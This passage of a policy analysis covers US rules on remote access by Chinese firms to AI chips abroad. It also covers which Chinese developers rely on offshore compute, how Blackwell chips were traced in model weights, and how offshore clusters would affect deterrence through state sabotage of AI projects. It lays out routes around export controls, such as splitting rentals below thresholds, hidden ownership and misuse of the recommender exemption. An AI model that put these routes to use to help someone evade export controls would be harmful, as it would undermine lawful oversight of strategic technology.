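Suppliers and lenders reacted before any court could consider these arguments. Nvidia halted chip shipments to Southeast Asia in late November 2026, according to a Financial Times story carried by CNA. Banks stopped work on the loan for ByteDance's Malaysian chips at about the same time. The rule itself was slightly more lenient. Shipments already on their way could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days, according to WilmerHale.

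A long halt in new chips for Chinese firms would eliminate at most 64 percent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress had forecast for foreign clouds at the end of 2027. The reduction will probably be smaller, because BIS may grant licenses and some customers will find ways around the rule. Chinese firms would still have access to the roughly one million H100-equivalents they were already renting.

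The Entity List additions of 23 November were more targeted and included Megaspeed and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. Suppliers need a license to send a listed company anything that US export rules cover. For Megaspeed, which buys and runs servers, this cuts off new chips and makes replacement parts harder to get. The effect on Apex is less obvious because it reportedly rented servers, and an operator might argue that renting it time on an existing server ships nothing. However, few operators that hope to buy more Nvidia chips are likely to rely on that argument.

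### Chips already installed

The rule applies even to chips that left the United States years ago. If a data center starts providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs BIS's authorization, even if the original export was lawful. Data centers that were already providing this much when BIS published the rule have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. BIS's guidance of 1 December 2026 confirmed that some existing providers could continue until then.

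BIS cannot enforce that deadline inside a Malaysian data center, and the penalties available to US authorities do not disconnect servers. An operator without a license after 90 days faces future export restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). US authorities can also seek fines or bring criminal charges for export violations, but these are hard to enforce against a company with no people or assets within their reach.

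The threat of losing future supply is strongest against operators that want to grow. By August 2026, Indosat was trying to borrow about 20 times what it had paid for the racks that INF Tech uses, so risking its next purchase to keep that one tenant would make little sense. Aolani also planned to expand and was in a similar position.

The same threat is much weaker against an operator that has already lost its supply. Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix are on the Entity List, so they have little more to lose by continuing to serve Chinese customers with the chips they already have. The United States can still put pressure on them through their landlords. One landlord, DayOne, decided to end its contracts with Speedmatrix within 90 days, which shows that this pressure can work without an order from the Malaysian government.

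An operator that loses its lease still has its chips, though. It could move them to another landlord's building, sell them to a company that serves other customers, or try to smuggle them into China, where they would be beyond the reach of host governments and American suppliers. Officials who want the chips to stop serving Chinese firms therefore need to know what happens to them after the lease ends.

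Chips that Chinese subsidiaries own abroad are a special case. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reaffirmed the license requirement for these companies but said that bona fide data center operators did not have to stop using equipment because of that guidance "until further notice". The new rule appears to require a license if the equipment provides more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese parent, but the May assurance may still cover smaller installations.

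The rule also can't recover models that Chinese firms have already copied to China. It formally removes the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, a control that BIS had never enforced.

Host governments can order a data center on their territory to stop serving a customer or to shut down, which BIS cannot do. The rule tries to give them a reason to cooperate. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists the measures BIS may consider against countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. BIS will also weigh a country's export controls and enforcement cooperation when it reviews licenses for the five named countries. Malaysia could therefore lose chips for American and local companies if it did nothing about Chinese companies.

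### Ways around the rule

The simplest gap in the controls is data centers inside the United States. As The National Law Review points out, section 744.24 covers exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover a chip installed in Virginia. This gap would matter if Chinese firms moved large training runs to American data centers, but it is also the easiest for Washington to close because the operators are under American jurisdiction.

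A Chinese company could also rent a little less than the limit from many unconnected data centers. To replace 36,000 B200s, it would need 109 sites with no more than 333 chips each. It would also have to use no more than half of each site's compute, or the 2023 test would apply. Splitting would work much better for inference than for training a frontier model. A company can send customers' queries to whichever site is free, but chips used for training have to work together, and connecting the sites would make them count as one.

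Hidden ownership could undermine both tests. The new checks should expose a front like the Kuala Lumpur company in the 2025 hard-drive case if the operator traces the ownership chain to its end. But the operator came up with the front in that case. The presumption against operators who refuse to answer does not help when an operator gives a complete but false answer, unless the supplier notices something else suspicious.

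The rule deliberately exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products, posts or videos to show to users. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security than other AI. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is an obvious candidate to use the exemption. The computing must be used only for recommendations, and the company relying on the exemption must file a report with BIS. But the same chips can train a language model, and only the tenant and perhaps the operator would know if they were being used that way. A large recommender cluster would also leave a company with computing power it could use for frontier AI if it later decided to break the rules.

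Licenses may be the largest gap. BIS will review applications under section 744.24 case by case, with no stated presumption of denial. It could approve rentals for inference but not for training, require regular audits as a condition of approval, or approve a great many rentals for commercial or diplomatic reasons. In January 2026, the same administration began reviewing applications to sell H200s to China itself case by case, so a similar compromise on rentals is plausible.

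### Doubts about enforcement

BIS has to enforce a complicated rule that it says other parts of the government wrote. In August 2026 it was still trying to map Chinese rentals of computing power. Satellite images won't help much with a limit this low, since 758 H100s need only about half a megawatt at their rated power. BIS will depend on what suppliers and operators tell it, and on leaks about those that lie.

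Rhodium Group estimates that the American compute advantage would double in 2027 if the United States enforced the new rule and also stopped smuggling and H200 sales. Enforcing the rule alone would have a smaller effect. Some Chinese customers would probably turn to smuggled chips, which become more valuable as renting gets harder.

Large projects will be the easiest to police. A 36,000-chip cluster needs Nvidia's cooperation, a multibillion-dollar purchase, a lot of electricity and usually a bank loan, and each gives someone a reason to ask who the tenant is. A few hundred chips in a mixed data center attract much less attention. The rule is therefore likely to work best against new frontier training clusters, which the United States most wants to prevent.

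Enforcement against existing clusters will be harder to judge, even after 17 February 2027. If a customer leaves, the operator may have complied, or the same developer may have returned under another name. If an operator ignores the deadline and wants nothing more from American suppliers, its Chinese tenants could keep using the chips until the hardware wears out, the landlord evicts the operator or the host government intervenes.

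## Which Chinese developers depend on it, and what happens if they lose it?

Moonshot and Alibaba appear to depend most on offshore chips, and DeepSeek probably depends on them least. The evidence is thinner for the other developers, and for some it doesn't show whether the chips they use are offshore or smuggled. If Chinese developers lost all offshore access, their next large models would probably be several months late, or up to a year late at the most exposed company.

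Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, singled out Moonshot and Alibaba in an interview with Lin. He said other Chinese developers train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic hardware.

### Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent

The Financial Times relied on two sources for its November 2025 report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models offshore, but later evidence makes the report more credible. For example, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary reportedly spent about $4.2 billion to reserve capacity in the region, although some of that capacity may have been for Alibaba's cloud customers.

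ByteDance is probably the largest tenant in Johor. DayOne, which runs the two biggest sites there, gets 69 percent of its revenue from an unnamed technology company with a leading short-video platform, and ChinaTalk thinks this is ByteDance. The revenue figure doesn't show how many of the chips train models. ByteDance relies heavily on Nvidia's technology. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* quotes a ByteDance advertisement for an engineer to run the company's main system for answering users' queries, using Nvidia's CUDA programming software.

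The evidence on Tencent is mostly about contracts. Tencent agreed to rent 15,000 B200s in Japan and lost a much larger lease with Oracle, but no public report links a particular Tencent model to a foreign data center. Tencent states in its documentation that it trained Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024, on H20s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China at the time.

### Moonshot

Moonshot rents the computing power to train its models and prefers overseas providers, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which cites a person with knowledge of the company's operations. This is the most direct public statement about any of these developers, though it comes from one anonymous source.

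Moonshot's deal in Indonesia is consistent with dependence on overseas compute. The company signed a $150 million contract to use a cluster of B300 chips there, then withdrew after BIS announced the remote access rule. According to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026), Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the price upfront, when 15 percent is typical. A company with enough chips at home would have had little reason to accept those terms.

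In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy director, alleged that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. He also accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that Kratsios cited US intelligence sources for his claim about the chips.

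The Chinese denials mainly concern distillation. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's improvements came from architectural changes, and China has rejected the broader American charge that its developers distill US models maliciously, according to ServerNews. The claim about Thailand is unproven, and the published statements don't address where the chips were.

### Identifying the chips from the weights

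Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the small research group Unemployment Labs, published technical evidence in November 2026. He concluded that six models from four Chinese developers carry traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300.

The method depends on the random numbers assigned to a model's weights before training adjusts them. The computer generates these numbers with a fixed algorithm from a starting number called a seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. Nvidia's software splits this work among the chip's processing blocks, each of which runs 2,048 parallel threads. The number of blocks affects where each random number ends up in the model, much as dealing the same deck of cards to more players changes everyone's hand.

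Training leaves some of the starting values almost unchanged. DePue searched the published weights for these values and tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip layout to find one that reproduced them, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report. The thread totals below are the number of blocks multiplied by 2,048.

| Chip type | Processing blocks | Threads | Matching models |
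|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200, H800) | 132 | 270,336 | The newest models tested from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun |
| Blackwell B200 or B300 | 148 | 303,104 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash; MiniMax-M3 |
| Blackwell GB200 or GB300 | 152 | 311,296 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro; Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro; Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash |

DePue also tested the method on real chips. A B300 reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of weights he had selected from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 445 of them exactly, while an H100 could not reproduce them. Barik reports in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* that the method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

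This is good evidence that someone used Blackwell chips to set the starting weights. It's weaker evidence that the developers used them for the months of training that followed, because they could have moved the model to other hardware. Unnamed researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly checked the results, but by mid-November no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

The method can't separate rented chips from smuggled ones. A B300 has 148 processing blocks whether it is in Johor or Shanghai, so it leaves the same pattern in both places. The weights don't record who owned the chip either. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes DePue's report as saying that the findings "do not establish where the chips were located". A Hopper match reveals even less, since Alibaba could have used H800s it bought legally in China years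 ago or H200s it rented in Malaysia.

### DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax

If DePue is right, the Financial Times' account of DeepSeek training in China on its old stock of Nvidia chips must be incomplete, because the United States has never allowed Blackwell chips to be sold in China.

Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a December 2025 report by the technology publication The Information that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips. Smugglers allegedly let suppliers install and inspect servers in Southeast Asian data centers, then dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. The Information had six sources, according to The Decoder. Nvidia said it had no evidence of such a scheme and called the reports "far-fetched". The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* says an American official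 told Reuters two months after The Information's report that DeepSeek's Blackwells were believed to be in Inner Mongolia.

These claims contradict the account that DeepSeek used only old stock, but they still place its training in China. DeepSeek therefore had less to lose from the remote access rule than Moonshot did.

Server size is weak evidence the other way. The smugglers reportedly preferred servers with eight chips, which are easier to transport. Such servers fit DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia mostly sells in racks of 72. DeepSeek could have rented such a rack abroad, or somebody could have smuggled one.

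Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, has the best-documented experience with Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in May 2026 and found that Zhipu was the only notable developer that had disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips. But a person familiar with Zhipu's plans told Reuters that the remote access rule could delay its next flagship model, which suggests that it still needs some foreign capacity.

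There is little public evidence about MiniMax or Ant Group beyond the Blackwell match. Both may have rented the chips abroad, but the evidence would look the same if they had used smuggled ones.

### New base models and updates

A cut-off would mainly affect pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of building a model. Pretraining teaches a new model general patterns from a huge data set and requires the largest clusters.

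Post-training improves the finished base model at particular tasks, such as writing code. Much of this work involves generating answers with the model and grading them. Developers can often spread it over smaller groups of chips, including some older or slower ones. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Lin that limits on remote access would have a major effect on the large pretraining runs that flagship models need. He expected American efforts to stop distillation to have a quicker effect because they interfere with post-training for intermediate releases.

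After a cut-off, Chinese developers might keep releasing new models steadily for some time by building on existing base models, even if work on the next generation had slowed. Zhipu did this when its new base model was late. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. On 23 November it instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters.

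### What could replace the rented chips

Huawei is the main domestic alternative, but it can't make enough chips. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Huawei planned to produce around 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far below demand. ServerNews cites an Epoch AI estimate that all of Huawei's 2026 output would have less than 4 percent of the computing power of the AI chips Nvidia ships worldwide.

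Memory is the main bottleneck. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor to supply data as fast as it can be used. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the world market. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains that the American restrictions of December 2024 cover HBM from all three. Chinese manufacturers make too little to replace it. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16 percent of Huawei's 2026 AI chips use Chinese-made memory, while the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

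Huawei's chips are also unproven for sustained frontier training runs. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship, V5, on them, and Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can run reliably for long periods. Huawei has brought forward the Ascend 960DT, a chip designed for training, to the first quarter of 2027. Even if V5 succeeds, other developers will need time to switch. Business Standard, relaying Nikkei Asia, reports that most large Chinese technology companies still depend on CUDA to train their main models.

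Chinese companies have also designed their own AI chips and had foreign factories make them, but the new American rule restricts this too. ChinaTalk, citing the Financial Times, reports that TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance and Baidu.

Licensed H200s could replace far more computing power than the other options if the US and Chinese governments allowed it. About 1.2 million of them would match all the frontier-usable compute that Chinese firms rent. But under the 50 percent cap on shipments to China, Nvidia would also have to supply American customers with at least 2.4 million H200s, though most of them want newer chips. The exporter must also certify that sales to China won't delay American orders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). To protect its own chip industry, China told its AI companies to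 hold off on buying H200s.

Older stockpiles of chips would soften the loss. For about a year, until October 2023, Nvidia could legally sell China the A800 and H800, slightly weakened versions of its best chips. Gregory Allen told a congressional committee that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China over roughly that period exceeded $9 billion. Those chips are now at least three years old and already in use. A developer can move them from serving customers to training, as DeepSeek did with some of its computing capacity in November 2026, when it limited the length of documents its chatbot would read. The developer loses users and revenue by doing this, and the chips must be in a large enough cluster to be useful for training.

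Smuggling has supplied several large clusters in China, including some with Blackwell chips, but industry insiders told the Journal that these were far from enough. Smuggling can also quickly become harder. After Malaysia began requiring export permits for AI chips in 2025, China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours.

Moonshot has stepped up its search for capacity in Europe, but it would face the same limit there as in Malaysia. In early December 2026, the rule still had a gap for data centers inside the United States. Some Chinese companies were exploring both Europe and the United States through local entities without obvious ties to China, but insiders considered this risky and thought clusters large enough to train new models would be hard to find.

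### Why Beijing might accept the loss

China's commerce ministry condemned the rule as an abuse of export controls, but the government may welcome some of its effects. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Developers have been slow to comply because Nvidia's chips are better for training. If they can no longer rent Nvidia's, they will have a stronger reason to solve the problems with Huawei's chips.

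Chinese chipmakers would gain customers. *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) quotes Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, as saying that the controls would slow innovation at Chinese AI firms but were "great news" for domestic chip manufacturers.

The best evidence that Beijing will give up some computing power for self-reliance is that it discouraged Chinese companies from buying H200s that the United States was prepared to sell them. But it gave up less computing power while those companies could rent better chips in Johor. Offshore rentals allowed China to reserve much of its home market for Huawei without making its leading developers train on Huawei's hardware. Without the rentals, China would find it harder to do both, and Beijing might respond by letting in more H200s.

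The long-term benefit is also uncertain. Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind American ones at first, but the Chinese industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks losing access could speed up domestic chip development, but told the Journal that "it is going to take a while."

### How long the delay would be

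ChinaTalk estimates that the remote access rule will give the United States about six months of lead, meaning that Chinese firms will reach a given amount of computing power about six months later than they would have without the rule. The estimate counts only computing power usable for frontier AI, including what Chinese firms use abroad.

The delay depends heavily on how much of the rented compute the rule stops. Each additional 10 percentage points stopped delays China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. If that relationship holds throughout, stopping somewhat more than half of the rented compute would cause a six-month delay, and stopping all of it would cause a delay of nearly a year. A broad reading of the exemption for recommender systems could reduce the effect considerably, especially if ByteDance is DayOne's main customer. Generous licensing or undetected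 rentals could do the same.

The estimates for individual developers are less systematic. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, with K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas access. The next flagship, K4, might then arrive around mid-2027. Moonshot's forecast covers only one especially exposed company, so it doesn't independently confirm ChinaTalk's figure for the whole country.

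GLM-5.5 is weaker evidence, since Zhipu was already behind schedule, partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't explain most of that earlier delay, though one source said it could now push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Some of the slowdown blamed on lost chips will be due to lost access to American models' answers, and outsiders will find it hard to separate the two.

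DePue's estimate of the chips involved suggests that even a strict cut-off might not stop frontier training. He calculated that five of the training runs he studied needed about 12,000 Blackwell chips between them, with a plausible range of 7,000 to 22,000. If those are B200s, 12,000 of them equal about 27,000 H100s, or roughly 2 percent of the estimated offshore pool. DePue isn't confident in the number. It also covers only final training runs, while developers need more chips for experiments and failed attempts, and the next models will be larger. Still, a developer that could keep a few thousand good chips together, at home or abroad, could probably repeat a training run like those that produced the Chinese models of 2026.

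A delay in computing power also doesn't delay model capabilities by the same amount. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers would expect Chinese models to be about 13 months behind American ones based on computing power alone, but their test scores are only about six and a half months behind. Distillation appears to close much of the gap. If it continued to make up half of any shortfall, a six-month delay in computing power would set Chinese models' capabilities back by about three months. The setback would be larger if American companies kept getting better at blocking distillation.

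No major developer had lost all its offshore chips by early December 2026, so estimates of the effect are forecasts. They suggest that new base models would be delayed by a few months to about a year, with the longest delays at companies like Moonshot. DeepSeek would probably lose much less time, because most of the evidence suggests its training chips are in China.

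## What would a strike confined to China leave running?

A disabling strike confined to China would not affect the chips that Chinese firms use abroad. These provide about a fifth of the firms' AI compute and perhaps a third of their frontier-usable compute. If the attacker destroyed 90 percent of the compute inside China and nobody acted against the chips abroad, Chinese firms would keep 28 percent of their total compute and 40 percent of the frontier-usable part. If they also lost 90 percent of their access abroad, both figures would fall to 10 percent.

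### The case for threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. They were concerned with superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might develop weapons that overwhelmed every rival, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Other states could not rely on its promises of peaceful use, so they would have a strong reason to stop the project before it was finished.

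*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modeled on the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction, for a standoff in which governments could sabotage each other's riskiest AI projects. The sabotage could range from covert interference with a training run to physical attacks on data centers. Ideally, the threat alone would lead each government to hold back its own riskiest projects. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) names one activity that would clearly justify disruption, an "intelligence recursion" in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers.

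China's offshore compute matters in the case where Beijing is about to reach superintelligence first and the United States threatens cyberattacks to stop it. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which shares its authors with *Superintelligence Strategy*, covers this case, though most of the commentary imagines China threatening American data centers.

### What the critics dispute

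Many critics doubt that such attacks would work. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *Refining MAIM* (2025), expects sabotage to delay a project but not stop it. A developer can restore a corrupted training run from an earlier copy, and an attacker would struggle to reach all the hardware when different organizations run it. The Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have. The essay also cites a small number of tabletop exercises in which the two countries sabotaged each other's AI projects and both carried on more slowly.

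Hendrycks and Schmidt's defenders can cite Hendrycks and Khoja, who say that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja also think the threat would be useful even if it didn't stop a determined rival, because it would make racing more expensive and push the rival toward less dangerous methods.

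Other critics doubt that governments would know when to act. In an example from AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and order sabotage, but China is only preparing a nationwide cloud service. Governments could also miss a real breakthrough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that a stable standoff requires each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects, but notes that states could improve both abilities.

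There is no consensus on how likely any of this is. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that threats or attacks by China delay American AI development by at least six months. The estimate is the product of three rough probabilities: 70 percent that China expects American superintelligence to disempower it, 60 percent that it then acts, and 60 percent that the United States backs down. The same reasoning could apply to American threats or attacks on Chinese AI development, but the numbers might be quite different.

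This debate is almost entirely about data centers inside the two rivals' own borders. Wildeford and Delaney come closest to the offshore problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, where they point out that a developer could move its training to other facilities after losing the first ones, but they don't consider facilities the developer already rents in a third country. The replies to the critics also don't explain whether a state that accepted the logic of MAIM would attack such facilities, leave them alone or ask someone else to shut them down.

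### A simple model

Let *s* be the share of Chinese firms' compute that is offshore, *d* the fraction of the compute in China that an attack destroys, and *c* the fraction of offshore access that Chinese firms lose. The fraction that remains is:

remaining compute = (1 − s)(1 − d) + s(1 − c)

The table uses one-fifth for all compute and one-third for frontier-usable compute. The values of *d* and *c* are illustrative because no evidence supports a particular number for either.

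| Destroyed in China (d) | Offshore access lost (c) | Remaining if one-fifth is offshore | Remaining if one-third is offshore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 82% | 70% |
| 50% | 0 | 60% | 67% |
| 50% | 90% | 42% | 37% |
| 90% | 0 | 28% | 40% |
| 90% | 50% | 18% | 23% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

The same formula can be written as (1 − d) + s(d − c), which shows the effect of the offshore share more clearly. Having compute offshore leaves China with more compute running if an attack destroys a larger fraction at home than Chinese firms lose abroad, and with less if the fraction lost abroad is larger. When the two fractions are equal, the offshore share makes no difference, which is why both columns end at 10 percent.

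Even a strike that destroyed every AI chip in China would leave a third of the country's frontier-usable compute running, because that third is in data centers abroad. ChinaTalk estimates this offshore share at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, but warns that its figures are illustrative.

Ending rentals could also remove more compute than a weak strike. If a third of the frontier-usable compute is offshore, cutting off 90 percent of it removes 30 percent of the total. An attack on China would have to destroy 45 percent of the domestic part to match that. If Mazarr is right about how hard it would be to hit hundreds of targets, a conventional attack might not destroy that much. An attack that only matched Stuxnet's 11 percent would remove about 7 percent of the total.

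### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts chips but ignores whether they can work together. An attack might leave the surviving 10 percent in China scattered among clusters too small to train a frontier model, while clusters in Johor stayed intact. The offshore chips would then be nearly all of the remaining compute usable for frontier training. Two companies operate the three Johor sites that hold most of the offshore compute researchers have located, so one operator's decision could cut off access to a large share of it at once.

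Engineers in China direct many of the offshore jobs remotely, so a war could disrupt their work or their connection even if every server abroad kept running. For their firms, the effective value of *c* would then be above zero before any operator acted. ByteDance would have less trouble because its AI team is in Singapore.

A strike would reduce China's ability to train new models and run existing ones for large numbers of users, but developers would still have their finished models because they keep copies of the weights.

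The formula also assumes that firms keep using the remaining chips in the same way, but they would probably stop serving some customers to free chips for training. If 90 percent of their compute were gone both at home and abroad, Chinese firms would still have about 360,000 H100-equivalents of frontier-usable compute, provided the clusters stayed intact. That is about 13 times DePue's estimate for the final training runs of five leading Chinese models combined. Experiments and newer models need far more compute than those final runs, but losing 90 percent would not necessarily end frontier training. The remaining chips might also become more useful as algorithms improve. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites continuing progress in hardware and algorithms as a reason to expect any regime of threatened sabotage to be temporary.

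The largest omission is probably the time China would need to rebuild. Before the remote access rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that compute inside China would grow by 2.4 million H100-equivalents between October 2026 and the end of 2027. At that pace, China would need about 20 months to replace 90 percent of the 3.6 million that the institute estimated were in the country, or about 27 months if the total is closer to the 4.8 million that ChinaTalk's figures imply. Rebuilding might take much longer in a war, which could stop imports and damage power supplies. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years.

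### Offshore compute as insurance

If a strike disabled China's domestic data centers, a working cluster in Malaysia would be extremely valuable because developers could use it to resume interrupted training from saved copies of their models, without waiting for new buildings or chips. The Malaysian state of Johor has large clusters of some of the best hardware available to Chinese firms, and Chinese customers already have accounts and working software there.

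To remove this capacity, an attacker would have to strike a state that was not its opponent, which would raise separate legal problems. It would also struggle to identify which servers were working for Chinese firms. Supporters of MAIM want governments to put AI data centers far from population centers and to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. Commercial operators have done almost the opposite in Johor, where large data centers just across the water from Singapore serve several kinds of customers.

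American strategists recommend this kind of redundancy for their own country. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and protect its AI infrastructure so that no rival expects to gain from attacking it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues for making the American AI industry more resilient. If dispersal makes an American program harder to disable, placing compute in Southeast Asia should have a similar effect for China.

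Having compute abroad could also make China less willing to hold back. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argued that a government might ignore the threat of sabotage because halting its AI program would leave it about as badly off as being attacked, since it would lose the program either way. With a third of its frontier-usable compute abroad and secure, China would lose less by being attacked than by halting, at least in computing power.

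Chinese firms went abroad for better chips, and there is no evidence that Beijing planned their offshore computing capacity as a wartime reserve. If Beijing had wanted one, it would probably have chosen hardware whose supply the United States did not control. It would also have had reason to prefer chips owned by Chinese companies, in countries that would keep them running despite American pressure.

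### Offshore compute as the exposed part

In peacetime, offshore chips are the easiest part of China's compute to take away. A foreign government would need force or sabotage to remove a cluster in Shanghai, but an operator in Johor can end a lease by written notice, and Chinese police could not stop it.

The events of 2026 support this view less strongly than they appear to. Oracle's canceled lease to Tencent, Nvidia's halt in shipments and the frozen bank loans mainly reduced future capacity, so they are poor evidence of how quickly an operator would disconnect a Chinese customer whose jobs were already running.

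There is less evidence on existing tenants. Bridge Data Centres removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites in February 2026, but ChinaTalk describes the 68.4 megawatts there as capacity Megaspeed was once slated to rent, so the removal may have interrupted little or no computing. DayOne gave itself 90 days to end its contracts with Megaspeed's subsidiary, and the remote access rule gave some existing providers the same 90 days to obtain a license. These examples support a high value of *c* over a few months, but not over a few days.

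Some operators would have a financial reason to delay. DayOne could have trouble repaying its lenders if it disconnected its main customer overnight, so it might want a court order or a promise of compensation first. A small operator that had already lost access to American hardware would have even less reason to hurry.

American policy might not stay firm either. In late November 2026, ChinaTalk called enforcement of the remote access rule "up in the air" after reporting that President Trump had pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang. BIS expected about a hundred additional license applications a year. Each license it approved would keep some Chinese access open, but American officials would learn from the application who the customer was, which could make a later cut-off faster if BIS kept good records.

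A long peacetime cut-off would make offshore compute less of a concern for both sides in a war. If operators ended half of the frontier-usable rentals and China did not replace them, the offshore share would fall from a third of the original total to a fifth of the smaller one. A strike that destroyed 90 percent of domestic compute would then leave 28 percent of the smaller total, or about 23 percent of what China had before the cut-off.

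### Cutting access before or after a strike

An attacker that cut off the offshore chips first would give China time to prepare. Developers could send checkpoints home and move their most important jobs, and the government could spread out or protect its domestic hardware. Officials in Beijing might also see a sudden, complete cut-off as a sign of a coming attack. The gradual cut-off that began in November 2026 is a weaker signal because trade policy is an obvious explanation for it and some customers can apply for licenses.

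The warning is mainly a drawback for an attacker that depends on surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to start with limited measures and increase the pressure, so that a rival understands the danger and has a chance to stop. Ending compute rentals could fit near the bottom of such an escalation ladder, although they don't suggest it.

Waiting until after the strike to have Chinese customers disconnected would preserve surprise, but the United States would not control how quickly it happened. American officials would have to tell operators which customers to disconnect, the operators would have to agree, and in some cases host governments would have to order them to. Meanwhile, the offshore chips could keep working. In ten days, 1.2 million H100-equivalents could provide 288 million chip-hours, about 100 times what DeepSeek reported using to train V3. The most advanced models of late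 2026 need much more compute than V3 did, and some of the chips would be busy with other work or unreachable from China. Even so, ten days would be long enough to finish a training run that was nearly complete and copy the weights to China.

The attacker could try to make both happen on the same day. To do that, it would have to warn foreign companies or governments in advance, and any of them might refuse, leak the plan or tell a Chinese customer. It could prepare the legal orders without explaining their purpose, but an operator might still want time to check an order that would end most of its business.

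How much a delay in cutting off access matters depends on how fast AI is improving. MIRI takes seriously the possibility that an intelligence recursion would move too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years. If the recursion took a year, operators might still stop the surviving clusters from finishing the work by ending leases within 90 days. If it took three weeks, only a cut-off before or during the strike would help, and even that might fail if the developer had enough chips left in China.

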